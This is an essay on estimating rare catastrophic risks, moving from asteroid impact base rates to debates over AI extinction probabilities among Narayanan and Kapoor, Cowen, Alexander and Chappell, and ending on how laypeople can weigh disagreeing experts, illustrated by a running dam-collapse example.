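Astronomers use a particular asteroid's orbit to calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth. They also estimate how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth, including asteroids nobody has discovered. This is a base rate, meaning how often an event happens within a set of comparable cases. The largest impacts are so rare that nobody has observed one, so astronomers extrapolate from small ones.

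Satellites record the explosions of small asteroids in the atmosphere. These records suggest that a 10-metre asteroid arrives about once every ten years, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two, as *NEOMOD 2* (2023) reports. Larger ones arrive less often, and the relationship roughly follows a power law:

N(>D) = k × D^(−b)

Here N(>D) is the number of impacts per year by asteroids wider than D. The constant k comes from recorded impacts, and b describes how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases. If b is 2.7, asteroids ten times as wide hit about 500 times less often, because 10^2.7 is about 500. If an asteroid wider than 10 metres hit every ten years, we would infer that one wider than 100 metres hits about every 5,000 years.

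The estimated impact rate depends heavily on b. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) extrapolates the rate from the flashes that much smaller bodies make when they strike the Moon. An object wider than 10 metres hits about once every 14 years if b is 2.28, but about once every 140 years if b is 2.7.

Astronomers can check the extrapolation by estimating the base rate another way. They count the asteroids that telescopes have found, correct for those missed, and multiply by a single asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth in a year. Earlier studies put that chance at about 2 in a billion on average, so a thousand asteroids would produce one impact about every 500,000 years. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) calculated the chance separately for different kinds of orbit, and its results overlapped with those from the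 recorded explosions.

The methods agree less well in other studies. For small asteroids, the count in *NEOMOD 2* implies intervals between impacts at least 1.7 times as long as the recorded explosions suggest. *The size distribution of Near Earth Objects larger than 10 meters* (2017) also found fewer small asteroids than some earlier estimates inferred from impacts. It suggests that each small asteroid may be more likely to hit the Earth than a large one, perhaps because some asteroids break into swarms of boulders that pass near it. Astronomers can investigate this explanation with further observations.

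The base rate also helps us interpret a warning about a particular asteroid, a connection that *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) develops. Suppose that asteroids of a certain size hit once every 1,000 years, and that astronomers announce a possible impact by one of them every ten years. Over a long period, no more than about one announcement in a hundred can come true. If the announcements typically gave a 20% chance, we would know that their estimates were too high on average, even if we could not check any of the orbits.

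### Why Narayanan and Kapoor call asteroids an exception

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: counting similar past cases, deducing it from a reliable model, and relying on a forecaster's judgment. These closely match Knight's. They regard a forecaster's judgment as a guess unless cases or a model support it.

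They call asteroids an "interesting exception" among threats to human survival because there are both past cases and a model to work from. The rate of large impacts can be estimated from thousands of small ones and the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests, with some assumptions from physics, show how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and collapse agriculture. They argue that this is possible because an asteroid impact is purely physical. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model for these. They also do not think that animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are similar enough to count as past cases.

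They describe the base rate, whereas the asteroid analogy is usually about a particular asteroid that astronomers have already found. This difference doesn't weaken their argument, because the odds for a particular asteroid rest on even firmer physics. But the lunar flashes show that physical extrapolation can also be wrong by a factor of ten. Astronomers can expose such an error with a second method, which AI forecasters lack.

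### Agreed methods and similar numbers

This most weakens the version of the analogy that uses Tegmark's disputed asteroid. When the estimated risk from 2024 YR4 was highest, the highest of the three estimates was only about 1.3 times the lowest. The gap had been wider in January, with CNEOS at 0.5% and ESA at 0.99%, and it narrowed as observations accumulated. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) separately simulated the asteroid's path past the Moon and found a 4.1% chance that it would hit the Moon, close to NASA's 4.3%.

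The three centres used their own methods but largely the same observations, so their agreement is better evidence that they calculated correctly than that the observations were sound. Even so, estimates of AI risk are much further apart. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. A quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

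If astronomers disagreed that much about a real asteroid, we would suspect an error in their observations or calculations. This supports the narrower reading of our verdict on the disputed asteroid, that we should listen to a divided profession only if it has a proven method. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI researchers have no such method, which weakens both the asteroid argument and the aeroplane argument. Both arguments can still be made with a weaker principle, that a warning from many of the people who know a subject best is some reason for caution, but that principle needs a separate defence.

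The arguments based on Russell's asteroid and the one in *Don't Look Up* are unaffected, because both take the danger as given. The sceptic's demand for evidence becomes more reasonable, because astronomers actually meet it.

### Evidence that arrives in time

When astronomers gave a worrying but uncertain estimate of the risk from 2024 YR4, the space agencies made more observations before planning a mission. They could wait because they knew roughly when better evidence would arrive and that it would probably settle the question. Their response counts against using the disputed asteroid to argue for immediate and expensive action.

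They were also fortunate that the odds fell before the asteroid faded from view. Otherwise, follow-up would have had to wait until 2028. *2024 YR4* (2026), which reports a search for the asteroid in old telescope images, judges that 2028 would have been too late to prepare a meaningful response, such as a mission to redirect it. The agencies would therefore have had to decide on a mission without knowing whether it was necessary. Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer who studied the options, told Borzych that speed would have helped if a similar asteroid had faded with odds of 10% or more.

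AI may be closer to that situation. Narayanan and Kapoor say little evidence exists that could change anyone's mind about the chance of extinction, and note that few people in the tournament changed theirs. If they are right, waiting for the experts to agree could mean waiting indefinitely. The sceptic's reversal is then a weaker case for delay, because asking for evidence first is sensible only if the evidence can arrive before the danger. Russell's argument about timing still holds, and is stronger when nobody can say when the uncertainty will end.

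### A natural cause and a human choice

People don't affect an asteroid's path unless they deliberately deflect it, so astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes and then estimate how much a mission would reduce it. The chance of an AI catastrophe without intervention is much harder to estimate, because people build AI, and developers already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that do what they ask. Two researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 1% may differ only in how careful they expect companies and governments to be.

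Russell's asteroid arrives in 2069 regardless of what we do, so every year of delay uses up preparation time. Superintelligence differs because people could postpone it by building it more slowly, which would also make the latest safe date for starting work later. They may fail to do so, since a company that slows down could lose to one that doesn't, but the deadline is partly a matter of choice. Russell's conclusion that distance in time alone does not excuse delay still holds for any date that people fail to postpone.

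The film's version of the analogy also fits AI imperfectly, because its scientists need the world to launch something, whereas people who fear AI often want companies to stop doing something. Stopping may be technically simpler but politically harder. The aeroplane analogy fits best on this point, since people build the machine and can decide not to board it.

### A danger with benefits

Because an asteroid brings no benefits, the cost of deflecting it is mainly the cost of the mission. Restricting AI would also mean losing whatever good it might have done. Such losses raise the probability of catastrophe needed to justify acting, as the dam example shows. Suppose emptying the reservoir would cost $100 million and would certainly prevent the $10 billion loss. That is worth doing, on average, if the chance of a collapse is above 1%. If the town would also lose hydroelectric power worth $400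 million, the total cost is $500 million and the chance has to be above 5%.

This weakens both the disputed asteroid and the aeroplane as analogies. People who would support a deflection mission at a 5% probability of impact might reasonably want a higher probability of disaster before giving up a useful technology or a flight out of a war zone. It weakens Tegmark's argument from *Don't Look Up* less, because he is answering people who treat the benefits as a reason to ignore the danger altogether. A hydroelectric dam that might collapse still needs inspecting, however much electricity it produces. Whether to drain the reservoir depends on the probability, on which the two panels disagree.

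## Whether not knowing is a reason to disregard a danger

The resident would not have to choose between the panels if they accepted the argument from ignorance. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar argument about AI in March 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander accused him of a fallacy.

### Cowen's argument from unpredictability

Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, points out that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea of the changes they would bring. Printing helped to produce the scientific revolution, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. People at the start of the fossil fuel era could not see much further ahead. Cowen's argument runs roughly as follows:

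1. Nobody can foresee the long-term results of a radical new technology.
2. AI is a radical new technology.
3. Therefore, nobody can foresee its long-term results, and every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely.
4. Stopping AI would not spare us this uncertainty, because the stable period that most Americans have lived through is ending anyway.
5. AI offers immense benefits, and if America waits, China may take the lead.
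6. Therefore, we should go ahead.

Cowen calls his attitude "radical agnosticism". He supports work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and has funded some of it, so he does not ignore the danger altogether. But he distrusts long arguments for doom. Destroying is easier than creating, so it is also easier to describe how a civilisation might end than how it will hold together. He therefore thinks that people who reason about the future from scratch will become gloomier the longer they go on.

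Cowen's argument is strongest as a comparison between two uncertain options. He imagines someone asking whether he would step into a plane without knowing if it could land, and he answers that staying on the ground is not an option. Suppose the town's wells are running dry, and it must either keep its dam or rely on an untested pipeline. The resident's uncertainty about the dam is then no reason to drain the reservoir, unless she is less uncertain about the pipeline. She might reasonably decide based on what she does know, such as the value of the dam's electricity. This version of the argument doesn't assume that a collapse is unlikely.

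It does require that she knows equally little about both options. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* objects that Cowen uses our ignorance of long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about immediate ones. Engineers can warn that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to world politics. Cowen accepts that we can predict the short term, if imperfectly. So his first premise doesn't settle the matter if an AI catastrophe would resemble a meltdown more than the Reformation.

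### Alexander's starship

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution), Alexander calls it a fallacy to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He also thought that things would probably be fine, since he gave AI a 33% chance of causing human extinction, but he objects to inferring this from uncertainty.

Alexander tests the inference from not knowing to harmlessness by imagining an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, but hardly anyone would conclude that it is harmless. Alexander says he cannot work out the strong version of Cowen's argument, but he guesses that Cowen may be relying on a low base rate, the large number of possible outcomes, or the lack of proof.

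### Low base rates and the reference class problem

Very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so perhaps we should start from a very low probability and change it only if someone gives us a strong reason. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* argues similarly that the base rate for human extinction is zero and that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there.

If the starting estimate is strictly zero, no evidence could ever raise it, as we saw with the resident who was certain the dam would hold. A very low starting estimate avoids this problem, but the base rate for the starship is hard to determine because no starship has come before. We need a reference class, meaning the set of past cases from which we estimate how often something happens.

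Alexander offers two reference classes for AI. The first is major inventions since agriculture. There have been about a hundred, and none killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. The second is cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*. There have been about a dozen, and he says that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk of about 100%. AI could belong to either class, since it is an invention and might also become more intelligent than we are. This is the reference class problem. The same event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and we cannot determine which class to use by counting cases.

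We can make the two figures less absolute with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

estimated chance = (past occurrences + 1) / (past cases + 2)

The inventions give a risk of 1/102, or about 1%, and the species give 13/14, or about 93%. Even the lower estimate isn't near zero, because a hundred safe cases are too few to rule out a 1% risk.

Neither class fits well. Earlier hominids did not design their successors, and a species that gradually evolves into another has not been killed by it. Most inventions could not pursue goals of their own. The class of inventions is also biased, because nobody would be left to count an invention that had killed everyone.

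The same problem arises with ordinary events. Suppose Panel Two had counted all large dams, of which 1 in 10,000 collapses within a decade, and Panel One had counted only dams made of the same clay, of which 1 in 10 does. Both counts could be correct. The resident would need to know whether the clay matters, which is an engineering question.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the difficulty of finding comparable past cases is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% depending on the data used, which is still accurate enough to sell insurance. Political events are harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who says that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a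 forced change of currency. Tetlock still finds such classes useful. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no past cases are similar enough to human extinction from AI, the hundred harmless inventions don't justify a low probability any more than the extinct hominids justify a high one.

### One outcome among many

Cowen writes that extinction is a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". Alexander reads this as arguing that if a hundred things could happen and extinction is only one of them, its chance is 1%.

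He applies the same reasoning to the starship. The aliens may want to trade, study us, convert us to their religion or colonise Venus, or they may have died long ago. If we listed a hundred such stories and treated them as equally likely, the chance that the aliens kill everyone would be 1%, and inventing another hundred would halve it, even though inventing stories doesn't make us safer.

This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for a die, because the six faces are physically alike and we have good reason to treat them as the basic possibilities. It fails when nothing tells us how to divide up the outcomes. The resident could divide the dam's future in several ways:

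| Possibilities she lists | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| It collapses; it doesn't | 1/2 |
| It holds; it leaks but holds; it collapses | 1/3 |
| It holds; a flood, an earthquake or erosion destroys it | 3/4 |

She knows equally little about the dam in every row. The differences come entirely from how she has described the outcomes.

Cowen is right that any specific scenario is unlikely, but a catastrophe can happen in many ways. If a hundred different events could each destroy the dam, and each had a 0.3% chance of being the one that did, the total chance of collapse would be 30%. His point is stronger against someone who is confident of one detailed story. An argument with nine steps, each 90% likely if the earlier ones hold, has only about a 39% chance of being right at every step, though its conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

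Alexander makes a similar mistake. He writes that if you have total uncertainty about a statement, such as "are bloxors greeblic?", you should give it a probability of 50%. That figure also depends on how we divide the outcomes, which he divides into the statement and its denial. Suppose we know only that a bloxor is entirely red, entirely blue or entirely green. If we gave each possibility 50%, the total would be 150%, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. The same would happen if we gave 50% each to the statements that AI will kill everyone, that it will make everyone rich, and that it will do neither.

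Alexander's rule is more plausible for bloxors, because we don't know what the words mean and have no other way to divide the possibilities. We are never that ignorant about a real danger. He doesn't use 50% for AI, and his main point doesn't depend on that figure. Anyone who says the chance of disaster is small needs a reason other than not knowing.

### No proof, therefore zero

Alexander's last guess is that Cowen treats anything unproven as having no chance of being true. He compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic. As he tells it, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, because nobody had yet done a study, but there was also no evidence that it couldn't. When we can't prove something either way, he says, we have to make a best guess. He would guess that an untested drug doesn't cure cancer, because most things don't. That guess relies on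 what we know about other drugs, and we have no such knowledge of starships.

Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, says that people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case. This is a claim about the burden of proof, which Price discusses below, and it differs from saying that the probability of catastrophe is zero. Similarly, a jury can acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty if the prosecution hasn't proved its case.

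### Cowen's reply

In *Thursday assorted links*, Cowen (2023) called Alexander's post a "gross misrepresentation". He complained that Alexander had ignored his claim that AI is coming anyway, his argument about China, and the possibility that we can't make AI safer until we have seen more of it. He also said Alexander had left out historical reasoning, Knight's idea of uncertainty, and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who doubted that planners could know enough to direct a society.

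Cowen's complaint is fair, because he didn't argue from uncertainty alone and Alexander's summary leaves out Cowen's comparison between going ahead and stopping. That comparison depends on claims about politics in 2023 that could be false or become false, such as that no international agreement was possible. Cowen's claim that AI is coming anyway is close to the argument from inability, discussed below.

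But Knight's idea doesn't help Cowen with the step that Alexander attacks. If we can't measure the probability of a catastrophe, we can't say that it is low, and Cowen seems to say so when he calls the catastrophe a "distant possibility". He can consistently claim either that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or that it is unlikely. If he claims both, he needs evidence that it is unlikely, which the unpredictability of printing doesn't provide.

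### Numbers that cannot justify a public policy

There are better arguments for disregard, and one of them concerns what governments may do. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a government must be able to explain its actions to the people who bear the costs. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In outline, they argue as follows:

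1. A government that imposes costly restrictions because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to the public.
2. Nobody can justify a particular probability of human extinction from AI.
3. Therefore, governments should not base costly restrictions on such probabilities.

Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Some companies and users would lose a great deal from such a ban, and they could fairly ask where the number came from.

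The second premise follows partly from the lack of a reference class or a reliable model. A forecaster's past success does little to make up for this, because a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of whether she exaggerates rare dangers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would give 1% to a danger whose true chance was one in a million. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing that the first forecaster was better. Under another, it would take about a trillion.

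This is a strong objection to quoting "10%" as if it settled a question of policy. But the principle about freedom also applies to inaction, because the council can't avoid relying on a disputed belief by leaving things as they are. If it keeps the reservoir full because it trusts Panel Two, it exposes everyone below the dam to danger on the basis of a figure that reasonable people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this difficulty when they note that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence of a threat to human survival.

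The principle also requires less justification for a less burdensome policy. The council would need a very good reason to drain the reservoir, but hardly any to pay for another inspection. The argument applies only to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of AI risk as academic work, and say that companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful. Even if the resident accepts everything they say, she still has to decide what she believes and whether to buy insurance.

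### Arguments that would sound convincing either way

Alexander himself has defended ignoring some arguments. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky's book seemed obviously correct to him, and so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Only after reading other eccentric historians, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another, did he conclude that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say and refuses to let clever arguments change his mind.

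The standard rule for learning, which we met earlier, supports him. In terms of odds, it is:

new odds = old odds × (chance the argument would convince you if its conclusion were true) / (chance it would convince you if its conclusion were false)

Suppose the resident thinks there is a 1% chance of a collapse, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then reads a persuasive article by a member of Panel One. If sound warnings convince her 60% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time, her odds should triple to 3 to 99, or about a 3% chance. If unsound warnings convince her just as often as sound ones, her estimate should stay at 1%.

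We can use this to improve Cowen's point about pessimism. If people could make persuasive arguments for doom whether or not it was coming, those arguments are weak evidence that it is. A layperson who has read a nine-part argument about AI and can't find a mistake should not become much more confident that doom is coming.

But under this rule she stays at 1% rather than dropping to zero. She keeps the credence she had before the argument, and the rule doesn't specify what that should have been. It also applies to reassuring arguments, which she is no better able to check. Alexander could rely on the professors because archaeologists broadly agreed. The dam engineers and AI researchers are divided, so a layperson who refuses to follow the arguments has no expert consensus to rely on.

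He also sees a drawback to disregarding arguments. People who take arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks only they can discover that something basic is wrong. He himself disregards only notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but he thinks most people should disregard many more.

### Alarms that came to nothing

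People have often predicted disasters that didn't happen. Cowen jokes about the objections someone might have raised against fire. When The Free Press reprinted his essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, its editor wondered whether Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google and was warning about AI, would one day seem like the people who said the typewriter would ruin romance.

Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* explains why a rule based on such a record can be both accurate and useless. *Rock is Strong*, a response to it, retells his example of a security guard at a pillow shop. Every noise the guard checks turns out to be the wind, so he eventually stops checking. Suppose he hears one noise every night and robbers come once in fifteen years. If he always says "it's the wind", he will be right on 5,474 nights out of 5,475 and wrong on the night of the robbery, the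 only night the shop needs a guard.

After so many false alarms, a noise is very weak evidence of robbers, and he would be foolish to call the police every night. Walking to the door may still be worth it, because that depends on how much effort the walk takes and how much the shop would lose in a robbery. Similarly, a prediction that a dam will hold is nearly always right, but it would still be a mistake to stop inspecting dams.

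The record is even less reassuring when the danger grows. Some people point out that AI safety researchers worried about models trained with a certain amount of computing power, then about models trained with ten times as much, and both proved harmless. Alexander calls this reasoning the generalized anti-caution argument. But if something will break at an unknown point, a careful person will start warning before it gets there, so there will probably be several false alarms before the true one.

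Suppose the operators raise the water behind the dam by one metre a year, from 30 metres to 40, and an engineer objects every time. At first the resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the dam can withstand all ten rises, and a 5% chance for each rise that it will be the one to break the dam. Five rises pass safely. The chance that the dam will break at some point has now fallen from 50% to 33%, because only five of the ten rises remain. But the chance that the next rise will break it has increased from 5% to 6.7%, which is the original 5% divided by the 75% chance that the dam would survive the first five. The false alarms should therefore make her less worried about the programme as a whole, but slightly more worried about next year.

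In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observes that the dangers that most concern people who study human extinction tend to be the hardest to analyse. We might reasonably give such a danger a 10% chance of leading to disaster when we first hear of it. If that estimate is about right, full understanding would show that roughly nine in ten such dangers are harmless, and we would stop worrying about those. The ones we still didn't understand would stay at 10% and end up at the top of the list. Most of the dangers on such a list are therefore probably not real, but that is no reason to put any of them below 10% before we understand it.

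### Chappell's case for caution

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues that ignorance supports taking a danger seriously. Chappell, in *X-Risk Agnosticism*, considers every kind of catastrophe that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, which people often call "x-risk", short for existential risk. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. There are several reasonable ways to estimate the chance of such a catastrophe this century.
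2. If you don't know which is best, you should divide your credence among them.
3. On some of them, the chance is disturbingly high.
4. Therefore, your overall credence shouldn't be extremely low.
5. A danger to everyone deserves some resources unless its chance is extremely low.
6. Therefore, you should support some work to investigate and reduce the danger.

One reasonable way to estimate the risk that humanity will wipe itself out is to note that it never has, which suggests the risk is very low. Other reasonable methods are to ask the experts on each danger, to judge the arguments directly, or to consider why we see no sign of other civilisations, which may be because most destroy themselves. Dividing your credence among such methods can change your estimate a lot. If you are 90% confident in a method that gives 0.01% and 10% confident in one that gives 10%, your overall estimate is about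 1%, almost all of it from the method you think is probably wrong.

Chappell thinks anything between 0.1% and 5% is reasonable and leans towards 1%. He admits that "these are all basically made-up numbers", but his fifth premise needs only a rough figure. He trusts that any given nuclear reactor has less than a 0.1% chance of catastrophic failure in his lifetime, but still wants it to have safety engineers. He would drop the demand for precautions only if we could put the risk at perhaps one in a million or less.

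The third premise is the most vulnerable, because somebody has to decide which methods are reasonable. Chappell has also written that if one credible model implies extremely high stakes, a 1% credence in it is enough, whatever the other models imply. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes this and calls it "the nontrivial probability gambit". Almost any frightening theory could pass the test if nobody had to show that it deserved the 1%. So the case for caution needs more than ignorance; it needs positive evidence that at least one of the alarming methods is credible.

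Chappell also allows that high stakes on one side can cancel high stakes on the other. This matters for Cowen's argument, because he thinks AI could help us deal with other threats to human survival. Someone who divides her credence fairly must give some to that possibility too. It counts against delay, but hardly against research into whether AI is safe, which would be worth having on either view. Agnosticism therefore supports investigation more clearly than it supports slowing down.

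### The argument of January 2026

Chappell applied the same approach to AI in *The basic argument for AI safety*. His full argument, which includes the principle about credible risks that we met earlier, is as follows:

1. It is only a matter of time before people develop superintelligence, and we should allow at least a 1% chance that they will do so within five years.
2. We can't be confident that humanity would long survive it.
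3. Even if AI improves slowly, people could credibly lose control of their future bit by bit.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment.
5. Therefore, the danger from AI warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

His 1% is the chance of developing the technology, and the chance of a catastrophe is lower. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction from it is 0.1%. That risk probably still supports his conclusion, because he asks only for research and precautions and does not specify what form they should take.

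fergusq (2026), a commenter on the post, rejects the first premise. In fergusq's view, the probability that superintelligence will arrive in any given decade starts at "way less than 1%", because there are so many decades in which it could arrive, and there is little or no evidence to raise it. Fergusq thinks that today's AI systems lack abilities that superintelligence would need, such as noticing what they can't do and learning it efficiently. The mathematician Ada Lovelace was already warning against exaggerated hopes for computing machines in 1843, during an exciting period in the field, and the first general-purpose digital computer was not built until 1945.

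The low starting point also comes from the principle of indifference, and it depends on dividing the future into decades. If we spread our credence evenly over the next hundred decades, each gets 1%, and over the next thousand, each gets 0.1%. If we spread it in proportion to the money or research going into AI, the present decade would get far more. David Mathers, another commenter, assumes for the sake of argument a 25% chance of superintelligence within a century. An even division would give each decade 2.5%, which he cuts to 0.5% for the next decade. He thinks this is still worth worrying about.

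Suppose that fergusq starts with a 0.1% chance of superintelligence. To raise that to 1%, the evidence would have to be about ten times as likely before superintelligence as in an ordinary decade. Chappell thinks we have such evidence, because AI's extraordinary progress surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could follow soon. Fergusq replies that most of the ideas behind the progress are old, that young fields often advance quickly, and that the experts have given no good evidence. They disagree, then, about whether surprising progress and worried experts are ten times as common just before a breakthrough. Even a modest ratio would be enough for Chappell, since he can agree that Lovelace's contemporaries had a 99% chance of soon hitting an obstacle.

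Yarrow Bouchard, a third commenter, objects that far more people, including many professors, believe in Hinduism than believe superintelligence will arrive soon, and asks whether we should also give Hindu doctrines more than a 1% chance of being true. Mathers answers that superintelligence, unlike the supernatural, doesn't conflict with known science, and that several of the world's largest companies are trying to build it. This seems enough to separate the two cases, but the argument then depends on how much we should trust particular people and companies. Fergusq notes that the companies have strong financial reasons to exaggerate.

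Fergusq also rejects the fourth premise, arguing that others already take the danger seriously and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. The second reason is a version of the argument from inability.

### When ignorance should lower a credence

If we would probably have found evidence of a real danger, not finding any is a reason to think the danger less likely. Suppose the resident thinks there is a 10% chance that the dam will collapse, and inspectors then look for cracks. If 80% of dams that will collapse have visible cracks, and only 10% of sound dams do, a clean inspection should lower her estimate to about 2.4%. If the inspectors never went, she also has no evidence of cracks, but her estimate should stay at 10%. The doctors in Alexander's story confused these two situations.

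If you learn that you are a poor judge of arguments, you should undo whatever change they made to your credence, lowering it if they were alarming and raising it if they were reassuring. The lack of an agreed method or a suitable reference class is not a reason to move it either way, and neither is the resident's inability to follow the engineering. None of these is a reason for her to settle on a probability of zero, 1% or 50%. She has to base her credence on whatever else she knows, which is mostly what the engineers think.

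Whether she can justify her number to other people affects what she may ask of them. If her 5% is only a hunch, the council shouldn't drain the reservoir because of it, but she can still buy flood insurance without anyone's agreement.

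## Whom to trust when experts disagree

In the early 1930s, physicists disagreed about whether splitting atoms could release enough energy to power or destroy a city. UnHerd asks what an educated person who could not check the physics should have believed.

The radiochemist Frederick Soddy had argued as early as 1909 that atoms could release energy on this scale. Ernest Rutherford, his former collaborator and the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, did not believe it. Experimenters had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split released energy, but so many protons missed that the experiment used far more energy than it produced. In a 1933 speech, Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine".

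The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split more atoms. Twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A layperson who trusted the most eminent expert would have been wrong.

Rutherford's example doesn't show that eminent experts are usually wrong. People remember his remark because it failed so badly, and they forget the times when a famous physicist was right to dismiss an idea. Rutherford was also right about the method he knew, but he wrongly concluded that no other method would work. A layperson could have asked him whether he meant that one method or every possible method. The resident could similarly ask Panel Two whether it means that the dam cannot fail or makes the weaker claim that it knows of no way the dam could fail.

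UnHerd concludes that the right attitude in 1933 was considerable uncertainty and some fear. That seems sensible, but an uncertain person could put the probability at 5% or at 60%, so the layperson still has to decide how much to trust each expert.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Two experts contradict each other, and a novice who cannot judge the subject wants a good reason to trust one more than the other. He considers five kinds of evidence that she might use:

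1. the arguments that the experts give, as far as she can follow them
2. the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
3. appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including their qualifications
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

The resident can learn something about each of these without becoming an engineer, but how much it helps her depends on details she may not be able to discover.

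### Arguments as a novice hears them

The resident can't check what Panel One says about water pressure inside the dam, but she can watch how the panels argue. Suppose Panel One says that Panel Two ignored a leak, Panel Two produces its measurements of the leak, and Panel One has no answer. Goldman thinks this kind of success in debate can be indirect evidence of expertise, even for a listener who doesn't understand the measurements.

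Winning an exchange between experts is weak evidence of being right, because some people debate well even when they are wrong. Panel One may also have stopped answering because its members thought the reply wasn't worth answering. As with the persuasive article about the dam, how far the resident changes her mind should depend on how much more often good engineers win such exchanges than bad ones do.

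She may learn more by asking the panels why they disagree. If both say the answer depends on whether water has reached the clay core, someone can drill a hole and look. That would replace a dispute she can't judge with a measurement both panels accept. This works only when the experts can agree on what divides them. A measurement like this can't settle differences in worldview, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that a follow-up study to the 2022 forecasting tournament on AI traced many of the disagreements to worldview differences that go beyond AI.

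### Why the number of experts can mislead

Suppose several engineers each judge whether the dam is unsafe, and each is right 70% of the time. An engineer is then 70/30, or about 2.3, times as likely to call the dam unsafe when it is unsafe as when it is safe, so one such verdict should multiply the resident's odds of danger by 2.3. If three engineers independently call it unsafe, she should multiply her odds by 2.3 three times, or by about 13 in total. But if two of them are repeating what the third told them, she has only one opinion and should multiply her odds by 2.3 once.

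Goldman argues against the idea that a novice should side with the larger group. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, they would agree with him whether or not he was right, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is.

A second expert's agreement is some evidence even if she is only partly independent of the first. Suppose a second engineer reads the first engineer's report. She always endorses a correct report, and she notices the mistake in a wrong one 20% of the time. She is therefore 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely to endorse a correct report as a wrong one, so her endorsement should raise the resident's odds that the report is correct by a factor of 1.25.

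In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but denies that opinions must be independent to carry extra weight. He may be right, because people's choice of whom to follow can itself be evidence. Suppose ten experienced engineers, with many colleagues to choose from, all rely on the same one without checking her calculations. If they are good at recognising competence, their choice is evidence that she is competent. A guru's followers give us no such evidence if they would have followed anyone charismatic.

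The resident therefore can't decide which panel to trust by counting the members of each. If Panel Two has twelve members and Panel One has five, but all twelve relied on the same soil survey, one mistake in the survey could make all of them wrong. She can at least ask where each panel got its data, which requires no knowledge of engineering.

The same problem affects surveys of AI researchers, who read many of the same papers and may share biases. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one of the main reasons people become AI researchers is that they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce this belief. A thousand answers from such a group are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones. The problem also affects researchers who dismiss the danger, because they too learn from one another.

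### Qualifications and who counts as an expert

Universities, licensing bodies and prize committees assess experts for people who can't. If the licensing body had struck off two members of Panel One, the resident would have good reason to prefer Panel Two. But both panels are qualified, so their licences don't help her choose.

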